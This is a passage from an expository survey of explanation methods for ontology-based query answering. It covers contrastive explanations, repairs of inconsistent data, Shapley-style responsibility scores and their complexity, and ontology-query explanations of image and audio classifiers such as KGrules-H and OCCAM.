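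The trivial hypothesis AI-Expert(Bob) also gives an explanation with four statements and the same mismatch score, so neither measure ranks the informative hypothesis higher. Finding small explanations is also harder for concepts than for individuals. Even in the simple description logic EL, deciding whether an explanation with at most n statements exists is NP-complete.

The original knowledge base allows Bob to be both a theorist and an AI expert, although the question suggests that he has to be one or the other. If the company adds the axiom that no theorist is an AI expert, a publication in machine learning would contradict the data about Bob. Mahmood and colleagues then add a fourth part to the explanation, the conflict set, a smallest set of stored facts whose removal would allow the hypothesis to be added without contradiction. In their example they name both A5 and A6, although by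 their definition either one is enough.

### Comparing patterns

Koopmann and colleagues start from a pattern, a set of facts with variables in place of names. In the hiring example, the pattern is Qualified(x), publishesIn(x, y), AI(y). When x is Alice and y is machine learning, all the facts hold, and together with the axioms they entail that the company hires Alice. When x is Bob, only some of the facts hold; these are what he has in common with Alice, and the rest are how they differ.

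We can choose Bob's y in two ways:

| | Bob's y is machine learning | Bob's y is mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| In common | Qualified(x), AI(y) | Qualified(x), publishesIn(x, y) |
| Difference | publishesIn(x, y) | AI(y) |
| In words | Both are qualified, but only Alice has a recorded publication in machine learning. | Both are qualified and publish in some field, but the data lists only Alice's as an AI field. |

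Koopmann and colleagues propose three criteria for a good explanation: a small difference, a small conflict set and a large common part. The two versions tie on all three, but under Mahmood and colleagues' later definition the first version scores better, 0 to 4. The first version swaps only Alice and Bob, so it doesn't treat machine learning and mathematics as counterparts. The second version seems closer to how people would compare two applicants with different specialities, but neither group tested this on readers.

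Koopmann and colleagues also distinguish between explanations that use only stored facts and those that may use entailed ones. In one example, all professors are qualified, and qualified nominees get a job offer. Alice is a professor and a nominee, while the data on Bob records only that he is qualified. With stored facts alone, the difference is that Alice is a professor and a nominee, which wrongly suggests that Bob needed to be a professor. If the explanation may also use the entailed fact that Alice is qualified, then both are qualified and the only difference is her nomination. However, entailed facts also bring back the trivial explanation that Alice gets an offer and Bob doesn't. Preferring explanations with a large common part helps to avoid this.

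Their definition also includes a conflict set. Suppose that, in the interview example, leading a group is the only way to be qualified, Bob is a postdoc, and postdocs can't lead groups. Ordinary abduction rejects the hypothesis that Bob leads a group. A contrastive explanation can keep the hypothesis and add that it conflicts with his being a postdoc, which may be what Bob needs to know.

Avoiding conflicts whenever possible can make explanations very large. Sometimes the only way to avoid a conflict is to introduce individuals that the data doesn't mention, and Koopmann and colleagues prove that an explanation may need exponentially many of them. Finding an explanation whose difference contains no removable fact is much easier and takes polynomial time, not counting the reasoner's own work.

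### Running times

Both groups tested prototypes on knowledge bases from a 2015 competition for reasoners and left out any with more than 10,000 axioms and facts. Koopmann and colleagues used one collection in EL with contradictions added, and another in ALCI, a richer language that can also express "or", "not" and "only".

| | Mahmood and colleagues | Koopmann and colleagues, EL | Koopmann and colleagues, ALCI |
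|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge bases in the results | 41 | 14 | 67 |
| Average time per explanation | 0.39 seconds | 2.84 seconds | 8.81 seconds |
| Longest time | 3.9 seconds | 387 seconds | 494 seconds |
| Average number of missing facts | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.29 |

The knowledge bases in Mahmood and colleagues' test averaged 1,335 axioms and 654 facts, while those in the ALCI collection averaged 1,603 axioms and 1,207 facts. The times aren't directly comparable, because Mahmood and colleagues asked about single named classes and used the method of replacing one name with another, while Koopmann and colleagues generated more complicated classes and searched for suitable counterparts. Their average times also cover only the questions that the prototype answered within the ten-minute limit, about 35 of the 50 for each knowledge base.

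Conflicts affected only 4% of Mahmood and colleagues' explanations and none in the EL collection, which suggests that the worst cases in the theory may not come up often. But the test data was rather simple. Koopmann and colleagues had excluded 23 knowledge bases in which every explanation came down to a single missing fact with nothing in common. Mahmood and colleagues tested only contrasts between individuals, and they call for a user study of whether people prefer contrastive explanations to plain justifications.

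### When the facts contradict the ontology

Sometimes the stored facts contradict the ontology before anyone proposes a hypothesis, so no situation makes the whole knowledge base true. The knowledge base then entails every statement, because an entailed statement only has to be true in the situations that make the knowledge base true, and there are none. For example, it entails both that the company hires Bob and that it doesn't. No answer is missing, so the question "why not?" doesn't apply.

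The usual remedy is to reason from repairs. A repair is a consistent set of stored facts to which we can't add any other stored fact without causing a contradiction. The axioms stay as they are, on the assumption that errors are more likely in the data. There are usually several repairs, and researchers use three main standards for accepting an answer:

- **Brave:** the answer follows from at least one repair.
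- **AR** (for "ABox repair"): the answer follows from every repair.
- **IAR** (for "intersection of ABox repairs"): the answer follows from the facts that all repairs share.

Every IAR answer is also an AR answer, and every AR answer is also a brave one. In *Explaining Inconsistency-Tolerant Query Answering over Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Goasdoué show how to explain answers under each standard. In a simplified version of their example, the data contains five facts about Clara: she is a postdoc, she is a senior professor, she is a junior professor, she advises a student, and she teaches a course. According to the ontology, postdocs and professors all have PhDs, only professors advise students, no postdoc is a professor, and nobody is both a junior and a senior professor.

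The data has three repairs:

1. Clara is a postdoc and teaches a course.
2. Clara is a junior professor, advises a student and teaches a course.
3. Clara is a senior professor, advises a student and teaches a course.

| Question | Strongest standard met | Why? | Why not a stronger one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Clara teach? | IAR | The record of her course, which contradicts nothing | There is no stronger one |
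| Does she have a PhD? | AR | She is a postdoc, or she advises a student | Those two records contradict each other, so neither is in every repair |
| Is she a professor? | Brave | She advises a student | She is a postdoc, which contradicts every record that would make her a professor |

Explaining an AR answer may take several alternatives. No single record about Clara's job is in every repair, but each repair contains either her postdoc position or a record that she advises a student, and each of these implies a PhD. The table gives the shortest explanation of this kind. Another explanation has three alternatives, that she is a postdoc, a junior professor or a senior professor. For the last question, either professor record would work just as well as the student record.

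Bienvenu and colleagues built these explanations into a query system that labels answers as "sure", "likely" or "possible", depending on which standards they meet. They tested it on artificial university data with more than ten million facts, to which they added contradictions. Explaining one answer typically took less than 10 milliseconds. Even when 29% of the facts were in conflict, the slowest explanation took under eight seconds. But one query averaged 4,210 explanations per "likely" answer, so the system also summarises them by listing the facts that occur in all of them and those that occur in at least one.

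### Adding facts to contradictory data

The answer was missing for Bob because the data lacked the facts needed to derive it, and for Clara because a stored fact blocked it. *The More the Merrier* distinguishes these two causes and applies abduction to the first.

Its example concerns a patient with diabetes who has passed out. One sensor shows high blood sugar and another shows low, which can't both be right. In the ontology, high blood sugar together with an insulin overdose leads to a diabetic coma. Either high or low blood sugar is a "glycemic crisis", and a crisis together with ketoacidosis (a build-up of acids in the blood) also leads to a coma. (Insulin lowers blood sugar, so the rule about an overdose would make more medical sense with a low reading, but the logic would be the same.)

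The knowledge base has two repairs, one for each reading. An insulin overdose explains the coma only in the repair with high blood sugar, so it is a hypothesis under the brave standard but not under AR. Ketoacidosis explains the coma in both repairs, so it meets both standards. Haak and colleagues conclude that a cautious doctor should look into ketoacidosis first.

Ordinary abduction requires a hypothesis to be consistent with the knowledge base, which is impossible if the knowledge base is already inconsistent. A natural substitute is to require that the hypothesis adds no contradictions. This can be too strict, because a true new fact may contradict an incorrect old record.

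Another complication is that adding facts can remove an answer. The following example, about a student named Eva, adapts an abstract one from Haak and colleagues' *Why not?*. The records disagree about whether Eva studied physics or chemistry, but they show that she passed her final exam, and passing in either subject means that she graduated. Under AR, it follows that she graduated. If someone adds a record that she failed the exam, this no longer follows, because some repairs now contain the failure instead of the pass. If someone then adds that she is on the alumni list, which includes only graduates, it follows again.

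The deletion algorithm for justifications works because adding statements never cancels a conclusion. Here it can, so removing facts from a hypothesis one at a time doesn't show that the hypothesis is minimal. A smaller subset may work even if every set between it and the full hypothesis does not.

Abduction also can't explain some missing answers. *Why not?* proves that an AR hypothesis for an answer exists exactly when no repair entails the opposite. One of Clara's repairs contains her postdoc position, which entails that she isn't a professor. Whatever facts we add, some repair will still contain that position, so it can't follow under AR that she is a professor unless someone deletes the postdoc record. According to *The More the Merrier*, nobody has yet studied explanations under repairs that both add and remove facts.

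## Scoring how much each fact contributes

An answer can have thousands of minimal supports, and a list of the facts that occur in them doesn't distinguish a fact in two supports from a fact in two thousand. Responsibility scores measure how much each fact contributes to an answer, so they can rank the facts. Much of the recent research on these scores uses the Shapley value, a tool from game theory that researchers also use to score the inputs of trained models.

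### Averaging over orders of arrival

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. A game has n players and a payoff v(S) for every group S of players. The empty group's payoff is zero. Suppose the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the payoff. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they receive over all n! orders.

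What a player adds depends on who is already there, but not on the order in which those others came. We can therefore group the orders by the set S of earlier arrivals:

The Shapley value of a fact a is a weighted average of how much adding a to a group of other facts S changes the group's value v(S): Sh(a) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S)]. The sum covers all groups S that don't contain a, and n is the total number of facts.

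The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the players in S arrive before a, and the second is what a adds to them.

To score facts, we treat them as the players and "does the answer follow?" as the payoff. So v(S) is 1 if the facts in S and the ontology together entail the answer, and 0 otherwise. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2024), in *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, study this score for ontologies and call it the "drastic" Shapley value. I​t is simpler to call it the 0/1 score. Unless the answer follows from the ontology alone, exactly one fact in each order raises the payoff from 0 to 1, and no later fact can lower it again. A fact's score is the fraction of orders in which it is the one that makes the difference. (This wouldn't work for queries that require some fact to be absent, which are the subject of *Responsibility Measures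 for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026).)

In the hiring example with A7 added, Hired(Alice) has the minimal supports {A1, A3, A4} and {A1, A4, A7}. The facts A2, A5 and A6 never change the payoff, so they score 0 and we can ignore them. The other four can arrive in 24 orders, and Hired(Alice) follows once A1, A4 and either A3 or A7 have arrived.

- A3 makes the difference only if A1 and A4 are already there and A7 is not. This happens in two orders (A1, A4, A3, A7 and A4, A1, A3, A7), so A3 scores 2/24 = 1/12.
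- A7 also scores 1/12, by the same argument.
- In the other 20 orders, the fact that makes the difference is A1 or A4. These two are interchangeable, so each gets 10 orders and scores 10/24 = 5/12.

The formula gives the same result for A1. A1 makes a difference when added to {A3, A4}, {A4, A7} and {A3, A4, A7}, which contribute 2/24, 2/24 and 6/24.

Before the company recorded A7, the three facts in the only support scored 1/3 each. Adding A7 changes nothing about Alice's publications, but it lowers the score of A3 from 1/3 to 1/12. The scores always add up to 1, so A3 scores less once the answer can be derived without it.

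The scores also depend on which statements we choose to score. If we take it for granted that machine learning is an AI field and don't score A4, then A1 gets 2/3, and A3 and A7 get 1/6 each. Bienvenu and colleagues make a similar choice in an example about poularde Nantua, a chicken dish that counts as "land and sea" because it contains both meat and crayfish. They score only the four facts about ingredients. Adding the fact about meat makes the dish qualify in 14 of the 24 possible orders. The fact that crayfish is a direct ingredient does so in 6, and the two facts about crayfish in the sauce do so in 2 each.

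If the axioms received credit too, the crayfish facts would score lower relative to the facts about meat, because the ontology classifies meat as meat-based directly but uses two axioms to classify crustaceans as "fish-based". The ranking of the ingredients would then partly reflect how someone happened to write the ontology.

### Adding up the supports

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, propose a family of scores that they calculate directly from the minimal supports. In the simplest one, each support has one point to divide equally among its members:

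score(f) = Σ 1/|M|, with M ranging over the minimal supports that contain f.

Both of Alice's supports have three facts, so each membership is worth 1/3.

| Fact | 0/1 score | 1/size score |
|---|---|---|
| A1, Alice is qualified | 5/12 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| A4, machine learning is an AI field | 5/12 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| A3, Alice publishes in machine learning | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| A7, Alice works in machine learning | 1/12 | 1/3 |
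| A2, A5 and A6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |

The total is now the number of minimal supports, which Bienvenu and colleagues regard as a sign of how robust the answer is. A3's score was 1/3 before the company recorded A7, and it is still 1/3.

The 1/size score is a Shapley value too, but for a game in which the payoff of a set of facts is the number of minimal supports it contains. This game is the sum of smaller games, one for each minimal support, in which a set's payoff is 1 if it contains the whole support and 0 otherwise. In each smaller game, the support's members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares of the 1, and all other facts get 0. A fact's Shapley value in the full game is the sum of its shares in the smaller ones. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that replacing 1/size with any other weight still gives the Shapley value of some game. A report of a fact's "Shapley value" is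 therefore incomplete unless it specifies the payoff.

### When the two scores disagree

Both scores rank A1 and A4 above A3 and A7, but they don't always agree. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) gives an example based on a recipe for sole from a 1903 cookbook. The query is whether the dish is fish-based. In the ontology, fish and seafood are fish-based, a garnish is an ingredient, and anything with a fish-based ingredient is fish-based. The data contains eight facts, f0 to f7, and the answer has three minimal supports: {f1, f2}, {f3, f4, f5} and {f3, f6, f7}. The seven facts in these supports can be added in 7! = 5,040 orders.

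| Fact | 0/1 score | 1/size score |
|---|---|---|
| f1, f2 | 1224/5040 (about 0.24) | 1/2 |
| f3 | 1056/5040 (about 0.21) | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| f4, f5, f6, f7 | 384/5040 (about 0.08) | 1/3 |
| f0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0/1 score ranks f1 above f3, and the 1/size score reverses that order. f1 needs only one other fact, while f3 needs two but can combine with either of two pairs.

Bienvenu and colleagues list four properties that any responsibility score should have:

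1. Interchangeable facts get the same score, as f1 and f2 do.
2. A fact scores 0 if it is in no minimal support, like f0, and more than 0 otherwise.
3. All else being equal, a fact in smaller supports scores higher, so f1 beats f4.
4. All else being equal, a fact in more supports scores higher, so f3 beats f4.

These properties rule out some scores, such as causal responsibility, an older score that can give the same number to a fact that is sufficient by itself and to a fact that needs another fact. But the properties don't settle how f1 compares with f3, because f1 has the smaller support and f3 has more supports. Both the 0/1 score and the 1/size score have all four properties.

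The Banzhaf value does too. It counts the groups to which a fact makes a difference and weights them equally. In the hiring example, A1 makes a difference to three groups of the relevant facts, and A3 to one. A1 therefore counts five times as much as A3 by the 0/1 score, three times as much by the Banzhaf value and twice as much by the 1/size score. So if a user reads that Alice's qualification matters "five times as much" as her publications, that ratio partly reflects the choice of formula.

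Shapley proved that his value is the only one that satisfies certain axioms. A modern version has four: players who always add the same amount get the same value, players who never add anything get nothing, the values add up to the payoff of the whole group, and the value of a sum of two games is the sum of their values. Bienvenu and colleagues argue that this result doesn't by itself favour the 0/1 score, because the axioms are about games, and what they mean for a query depends on how we turn the query into a game. With a 0/1 payoff, the axiom about sums makes no sense, because two queries that both hold would add up to a payoff of 2, which no yes-or-no query can have. They also question why the total should be 1 for every answer, however many supports it has.

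The 0/1 score can be hard to interpret because the scores must add up to a fixed total. In one example, fact A belongs to two supports of three facts each, while fact B belongs to one support of three and one of four. A seems to contribute more, but it gets the lower score because its supports overlap with other supports that contain neither A nor B. Deleting two facts that share no support with A or B reverses the ranking. The 1/size score is unaffected by these overlaps and ranks A above B in both cases.

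The 1/size score also gives results that some people will find odd. A fact that is sufficient together with any one of three others scores 3/2, while a fact that is sufficient by itself may score only 1. Under the 0/1 score, no fact can score higher than one that is sufficient by itself. Bienvenu and colleagues also define weights that always rank the fact with the smallest support highest, and others that always rank the fact with the most supports highest. They see no conceptual reason to think either the 0/1 score or the 1/size score explains answers better, though they consider the 1/size score simpler. They leave an experimental comparison to future work.

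### Which ontologies allow fast scoring

Scoring is a counting problem. For the 1/size score, we need to know how many minimal supports of each size contain the fact. If N_k(D) is the number of minimal supports with k facts in the data D, then

score(f) = Σ (1/k) × [N_k(D) − N_k(D ∖ {f})], with k ranging over the possible sizes.

Alice's answer has two supports of size three, and one remains if we delete A3, so A3 scores 1/3 × (2 − 1) = 1/3. Conversely, we can count the supports by adding up the scores of all the facts, so scoring is infeasible whenever counting is.

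Software can sometimes count supports even when there are too many to list. But in many cases the counting problem is #P-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would also solve many other counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

The results depend on the ontology language and the query:

| Ontology and query | 0/1 score | 1/size score |
|---|---|---|
| DL-Lite_R, query with one condition | Fast | Fast |
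| DL-Lite_R, fixed ontology and query with several conditions | #P-hard for some queries, at least if some facts are exempt from scoring | Fast |
| Combined conditions (⊓), ontology can grow | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| One axiom of the form ∃r.A ⊑ A | #P-hard | #P-hard |

In the first case, every minimal support is a single fact. If m facts are each enough on their own, each scores 1/m by the first method and 1 by the second.

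The 1/size score can be computed quickly in the second case because software can rewrite the ontology and query as an ordinary database query, which limits the size of the supports. The same is true of the hiring ontology, although it isn't in DL-Lite_R. No minimal support for Hired(Alice) has more than three facts, however much data the company collects, so with n facts there are at most n³ sets to check. Bienvenu and colleagues show that a database system can do the counting with short SQL queries.

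The software can't just count the ways the query matches the data. Suppose someone queries whether two people manage each other, and the data records that Ann manages Ben and Ben manages Ann. The query matches twice, because Ann can fill either role, but both matches use the same two facts, so there is only one support. The problem doesn't arise if no fact can play two parts in a query. Scoring such queries over DL-Lite_R stays fast even as the ontology and query grow, provided the conditions connect in a roughly tree-like way. In a well-known benchmark, no fact can play two parts in 8 of the 14 queries, and the same is true of the other 6 once someone removes their redundant conditions.

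For combined conditions, the proof encodes a network in the ontology. Each minimal support then corresponds to a set of points that touches every link but would miss at least one if any point were removed. Counting such sets is #P-hard.

The recipe ontology belongs in the last row because it has the axiom that anything with a fish-based ingredient is fish-based. (Bienvenu and colleagues at one point describe the ontology as DL-Lite, but DL-Lite doesn't allow this axiom.) A dish can have a garnish that contains a sauce that contains a stock, so there is no limit to how many facts a support may need. Counting supports then amounts to counting routes through a network. Bienvenu and colleagues conjecture that the 1/size score is #P-hard for every combination of ontology and query that software can't rewrite as a database query.

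When axioms are scored as well as facts, computing the 0/1 score is #P-hard for even simpler ontologies. Bienvenu and colleagues prove this for ontologies that contain only axioms like "every crustacean is seafood", since chains of such axioms also form routes through a network.

The 0/1 score is easy to estimate by drawing random orders and counting how often each fact makes the difference. However, making the estimate ten times more precise takes about a hundred times as many orders, and a fact that never makes the difference in the sample may still have a small positive score. A method whose error was always small relative to the score would have to distinguish these facts from irrelevant ones, which is NP-hard for the network-like cases.

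### Which facts work together

In the recipe example, f4, f5, f6 and f7 all have the same score under both methods. The supports pair f4 with f5 and f6 with f7, but every score in the table would be the same if they paired f4 with f6 and f5 with f7. The pairing matters to someone who doubts two of the records. With the actual pairs, deleting f4 and f5 leaves {f3, f6, f7} intact, while deleting f4 and f6 breaks both supports that contain f3. With the other pairs, the effects would be reversed.

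The scores also don't show whether an answer would still follow if a single fact were removed. A1 in the hiring example and f3 in the recipe both get a 1/size score of 2/3. It no longer follows that the company hires Alice if A1 is removed, but the dish is still fish-based without f3 because f1 and f2 are enough.

A user also can't tell from equal scores whether two facts work only together or can replace each other. The facts f1 and f2 have equal scores and work only together. A3 and A7 also have equal scores, but either can replace the other, and their scores would be the same whichever one the reasoner had used.

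## Using ontology queries to explain a trained model

Justifications, proofs and responsibility scores explain answers that a knowledge base entails, but a trained model's output usually isn't such an answer. An image classifier, for example, turns pixel values into a label like "zoo" without using any facts or axioms. People can still study the classifier by describing its inputs in a knowledge base and comparing those descriptions with its outputs.

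Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*, start with items that people have described in a knowledge base. (A knowledge graph is a set of facts that we can draw as a network of things and relations.) They run the classifier on these items, collect the ones it puts in class Y, and search for a query whose certain answers are exactly those items. Database researchers call this query reverse engineering, because it works back from the answers to the query.

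### From outputs to a query

*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, by the same group, gives the example of a classifier that predicts from recordings of coughs who should seek medical advice. Few doctors could make sense of an explanation in terms of sound waves, so medical staff describe the five patients in the example in clinical terms.

| Patient | Recorded findings | Classifier's output |
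|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sore throat | No advice needed |
| 2 | Dyspnoea (shortness of breath) | No advice needed |
| 3 | Sore throat, dyspnoea | Seek advice |
| 4 | Sore throat, dry cough | Seek advice |
| 5 | Sore throat, loose cough | Seek advice |

The ontology classifies dry and loose coughs as coughs, and coughs and dyspnoea as lung findings. A query for patients with a sore throat and a lung finding therefore returns patients 3, 4 and 5, exactly the ones the classifier flagged. Without the ontology, no similar query would return only these three, because the only recorded finding they share is a sore throat, which patient 1 also has.

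The group's algorithm, KGrules-H, builds queries from the individual patients upwards:

1. It adds every fact that the axioms imply, so that it no longer needs the axioms. Patient 4's dry cough now also counts as a cough and a lung finding.
2. For each flagged patient, it writes the most detailed query that the patient satisfies, by taking all the connected facts and replacing names with variables.
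3. It picks the two most similar queries and merges them into one that returns everyone whom either of them returned.
4. It saves the merged query, puts it in place of the two original ones, and repeats step 3 until only one query is left.

The queries for patients 4 and 5 are the most similar. To merge them, the algorithm pairs each finding of one patient with each finding of the other and keeps what each pair has in common. The two sore throats give "sore throat", and the dry and loose coughs give "cough". Pairing a sore throat with a cough gives only "finding", which adds nothing, so the algorithm drops it. The merged query, "sore throat and cough", returns patients 4 and 5. Merging it with the query for patient 3 turns "cough" into "lung finding", because cough and dyspnoea are both lung findings.

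Three scores measure how well a query fits. If A is the set of the query's certain answers and P is the set of items that the classifier puts in the class, then

precision = |A ∩ P| / |A|, recall = |A ∩ P| / |P|, degree = |A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|.

| Query | Patients returned | Precision | Recall | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat and lung finding | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cough | 4, 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
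| Sore throat | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dyspnoea | 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

### What the guarantees cover

Each query corresponds to a rule that if a described item satisfies the query, the classifier puts it in the class. The researchers call a rule "correct" if it follows logically from the knowledge base and the classifier's outputs. They prove that a rule is correct exactly when every certain answer to its query is in the class, so the first two queries in the table give correct rules.

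The merging method also guarantees that if some query returns exactly the items in the class, the last merged query does too. If no such query exists, the last merged query returns every item in the class and as few other items as possible.

Both guarantees apply only to the described items. The cough rule concerns five patients, and it would still be correct if the classifier classified a sixth patient with a sore throat and dyspnoea differently. A correct rule may also explain very little, because a query that returns a single flagged patient has a precision of 1.

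Richer descriptions don't necessarily help, because a larger vocabulary makes it more likely that some query separates the two groups by coincidence. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers* compares this to overfitting, in which a trained model picks up accidental patterns in its data. One safeguard is to test the rules on items that weren't used in the search.

Merging with the guarantee takes a lot of computation. If there are n items and each one's first query has up to m variables, the last query can have as many as mⁿ. The group therefore also tried discarding queries above a size limit, and pairing each variable with at most one other. Both shortcuts are faster but lose the guarantee. The first step, adding all the implied facts, can also fail. If an ontology contains the axiom that every employee has a manager who is an employee, this step produces an endless chain of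 unnamed managers.

### How well the queries fit in practice

The most convincing published test uses CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes in which the creators planted misleading patterns. Every picture in class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training pictures, but its colour is random in the test pictures. The classifier correctly labelled 99.4% of the validation pictures, which have the same pattern as the training pictures, but only 118 of the 750 class 1 test pictures.

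KGrules-H found a correct rule for class 1: the picture contains a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object. The rule covers 83 of the 125 pictures that the classifier put in the class. When the researchers dropped the metal object, the rule was still correct and covered 93. When they kept the metal object but dropped "grey", the query returned 108 pictures in the class and 547 outside it. So among the pictures with a large cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object, the classifier put all 83 with a large grey cube in class 1, but only 25 of the other 572.

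This is better evidence about the classifier than a good fit usually provides, because the cube's colour is random in the test pictures. It is therefore unlikely that some unrecorded feature always accompanies grey cubes and is the real cause of the classifier's output.

A rule's exceptions can be informative too. The query for a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere returned 750 pictures, and the classifier put all but two of them in class 3. Both exceptions contained a large grey cube.

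The 2022 method also did well on this collection. Dervakos and colleagues report that its four rules agreed with the classifier on 85% of the pictures. Skope-Rules, a method designed for tables of data, needed 20 rules to reach 77%, and RuleMatrix, another method for tables, reached 58% with 42 rules. On a table of mushroom characteristics, which involved no images or ontologies, all three methods agreed with the classifier almost perfectly. Papers in this field call this agreement "fidelity". It isn't a test of faithfulness, because the rules can give the same outputs as the classifier for different reasons.

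Some rules reflect the descriptions more than the classifier. One of Dervakos and colleagues' rules for wild animals required a nose, an ear and a plant. The researchers attribute this rule to a flaw in the data, because they found that the annotators had recorded body parts in some photographs and not in others. Their investigation gave more support to another rule, that the classifier puts pictures with a surfboard in the aquatic animal class. The classifier probably associated the sea with aquatic animals.

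The open-world assumption also limits what a query can express. In a test on handwritten digits, the knowledge base described each digit as a set of lines. The best correct rule for the digit 1 covered only two of the 30 images that the classifier had labelled 1. A typical 1 is a single stroke, but many other digits contain a similar stroke. To distinguish a 1 from those digits, a query would have to exclude images with other lines, which these queries can't do. Even if they could, a line missing from the data would count as unknown rather than absent.

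The researchers studied an image classifier that often confused the labels "desert road" and "desert sand". Among 273 photographs with one of these labels, a query for pictures that show an animal had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.84 for "desert road". Pictures with roads and vehicles tended to get the label "desert sand". The researchers suspect that some of the classifier's training images had the wrong labels. They also made heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to the output, and several highlighted a giraffe. But in one photograph of a giraffe, the classifier seemed to respond mostly to the dry grass.

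### A query that fits but is unfaithful

Suppose a classifier responds only to grass, and we try to explain its labels for ten images. The knowledge base lists the animals in each image but does not describe the ground.

| Images | Animal | Grass | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes | Y |
| 6 | Yes | No | Not Y |
| 7 to 10 | No | No | Not Y |

The query "shows an animal" returns images 1 to 6. Five of these six have the label Y, so the precision is 5/6. The query returns every image with that label, so the recall is 1. Although it fits the labels well, the query incorrectly describes what the classifier responds to.

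The query's answers have sound justifications. Image 1 is an answer because it shows a giraffe and giraffes are animals. If we delete the fact about the giraffe, the query no longer returns image 1, just as the hiring query no longer returns Alice without A3. But the classifier never had access to that fact, so its label for image 1 stays the same. To test this explanation we have to alter the images:

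| Altered image | Label if the classifier responded to animals | Actual label |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 without the animal | Not Y | Y |
| Image 1 with sand in place of the grass | Y | Not Y |
| Image 7 with an animal added | Y | Not Y |
| Image 7 with grass added | Not Y | Y |

Image 6 is the only sign of the mistake among the original images. Without it, the query would have had a precision of 1, and the rule about animals would have been "correct" in the technical sense.

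If someone records the grass in the knowledge base, the query "shows grass" fits perfectly and replaces the query about animals. But a perfect fit wouldn't prove that the classifier detects grass, because it might respond to anything green. Testing it on an image of a green carpet would help distinguish the two explanations.

The KGrules-H paper acknowledges that nothing guarantees a link between the terms in a query and what the classifier uses. It mentions another researcher's proposal to call such results a "summary of predictions", but keeps the word "explanation" because it is customary in the field.

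### Removing objects from images

A method called OCCAM automates part of this test. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, combine several existing trained models to alter each image:

1. A language model that can process images lists what it finds in the picture, such as "beak" or "feathers".
2. A second program marks the region that each listed item occupies. OCCAM drops any item that this program can't locate.
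3. A third program removes one region at a time and fills the gap to match its surroundings.
4. The classifier processes each altered picture, and OCCAM records how far its confidence in the original label falls.

The score of concept k in image x is f(x) − f(x without k), where f is the classifier's confidence in the label it originally gave x. In the grass example, removing the animal would barely change the confidence, but removing the grass would reduce it sharply. Nobody would have to add "grass" to a vocabulary beforehand, though the language model would have to list it.

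OCCAM builds its ontology only after these experiments, storing the classes, images, concepts and scores as a knowledge graph. A query can then retrieve, for instance, the average drop in confidence for each concept in a class. The graph therefore includes measurements of the classifier's behaviour, whereas the facts behind a reverse-engineered query only describe the images.

The measurements still need careful interpretation. In one example, a language model used the ontology to write a report on how the classifier recognises macaws. The average drops were very large for "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage" and very small for "beak" and "eye", so the report suggested that the classifier doesn't mainly rely on the beak or the eye. But removing the parrot also removes its beak and eyes. A small drop for the beak alone could mean that the rest of the bird is enough to identify it, just as Alice's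 job at the company makes up for a missing publication.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that needs access to the classifier's internals, on 15,380 images. For ResNet50, a common image classifier, removing the concepts that OCCAM identified reduced confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for CE-FAM. The largest drop per image averaged 94% for OCCAM and 84% for CE-FAM. The researchers counted any rise in confidence as zero and did not adjust for how much of the image each method removed. For one of the three classifiers tested, CE-FAM located concepts better than OCCAM on all three measures.

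The repaired images might also look unnatural, in which case the classifier could be reacting to the repair. The researchers compared the repaired images with the originals as a group and found very little difference. That makes widespread damage unlikely, but some individual images could still look odd without changing the group result much.

They also removed influential concepts from images given to CLIP, a family of trained models that match images with text. The accuracy of one version fell from 69% to 23% without one concept, 11% without two and 7% without three. Removing random regions of the same size would show how much of this fall is due to the particular concepts.

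Russo and colleagues tested whether the ontology itself helps by having a language model write reports on five classes from the same measurements in three formats. Thirty human raters gave the reports based on the ontology an average of 4.70 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for those based on plain text and 4.33 for those based on a structured list. Four other language models also preferred the reports based on the ontology. But the raters judged the reports against a set of images, so their scores are evidence of plausibility. The evidence of faithfulness comes from removing the objects, and it would be the same without an ontology.

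### Describing neurons with ontology concepts

Researchers who can look inside a neural network can also search for descriptions of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. For each input, a neuron produces a number called its activation. Concept induction searches for a description, in the terms of an ontology, that fits the inputs with high activations but not those with low ones. This resembles query reverse engineering, with a neuron in place of a class. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) used concept induction in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* to label the neurons of an image classifier with terms from a hierarchy of about two million classes based on Wikipedia.

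Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied the method to a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each of the 64 neurons in one layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the images that produced at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation in a positive set P, and those that produced at most 20% in a negative set N.
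2. They linked the objects that annotators had marked in each image to the Wikipedia hierarchy, which gave a knowledge base K.
3. A program searched for a description E that applies to the images in P and not to those in N.
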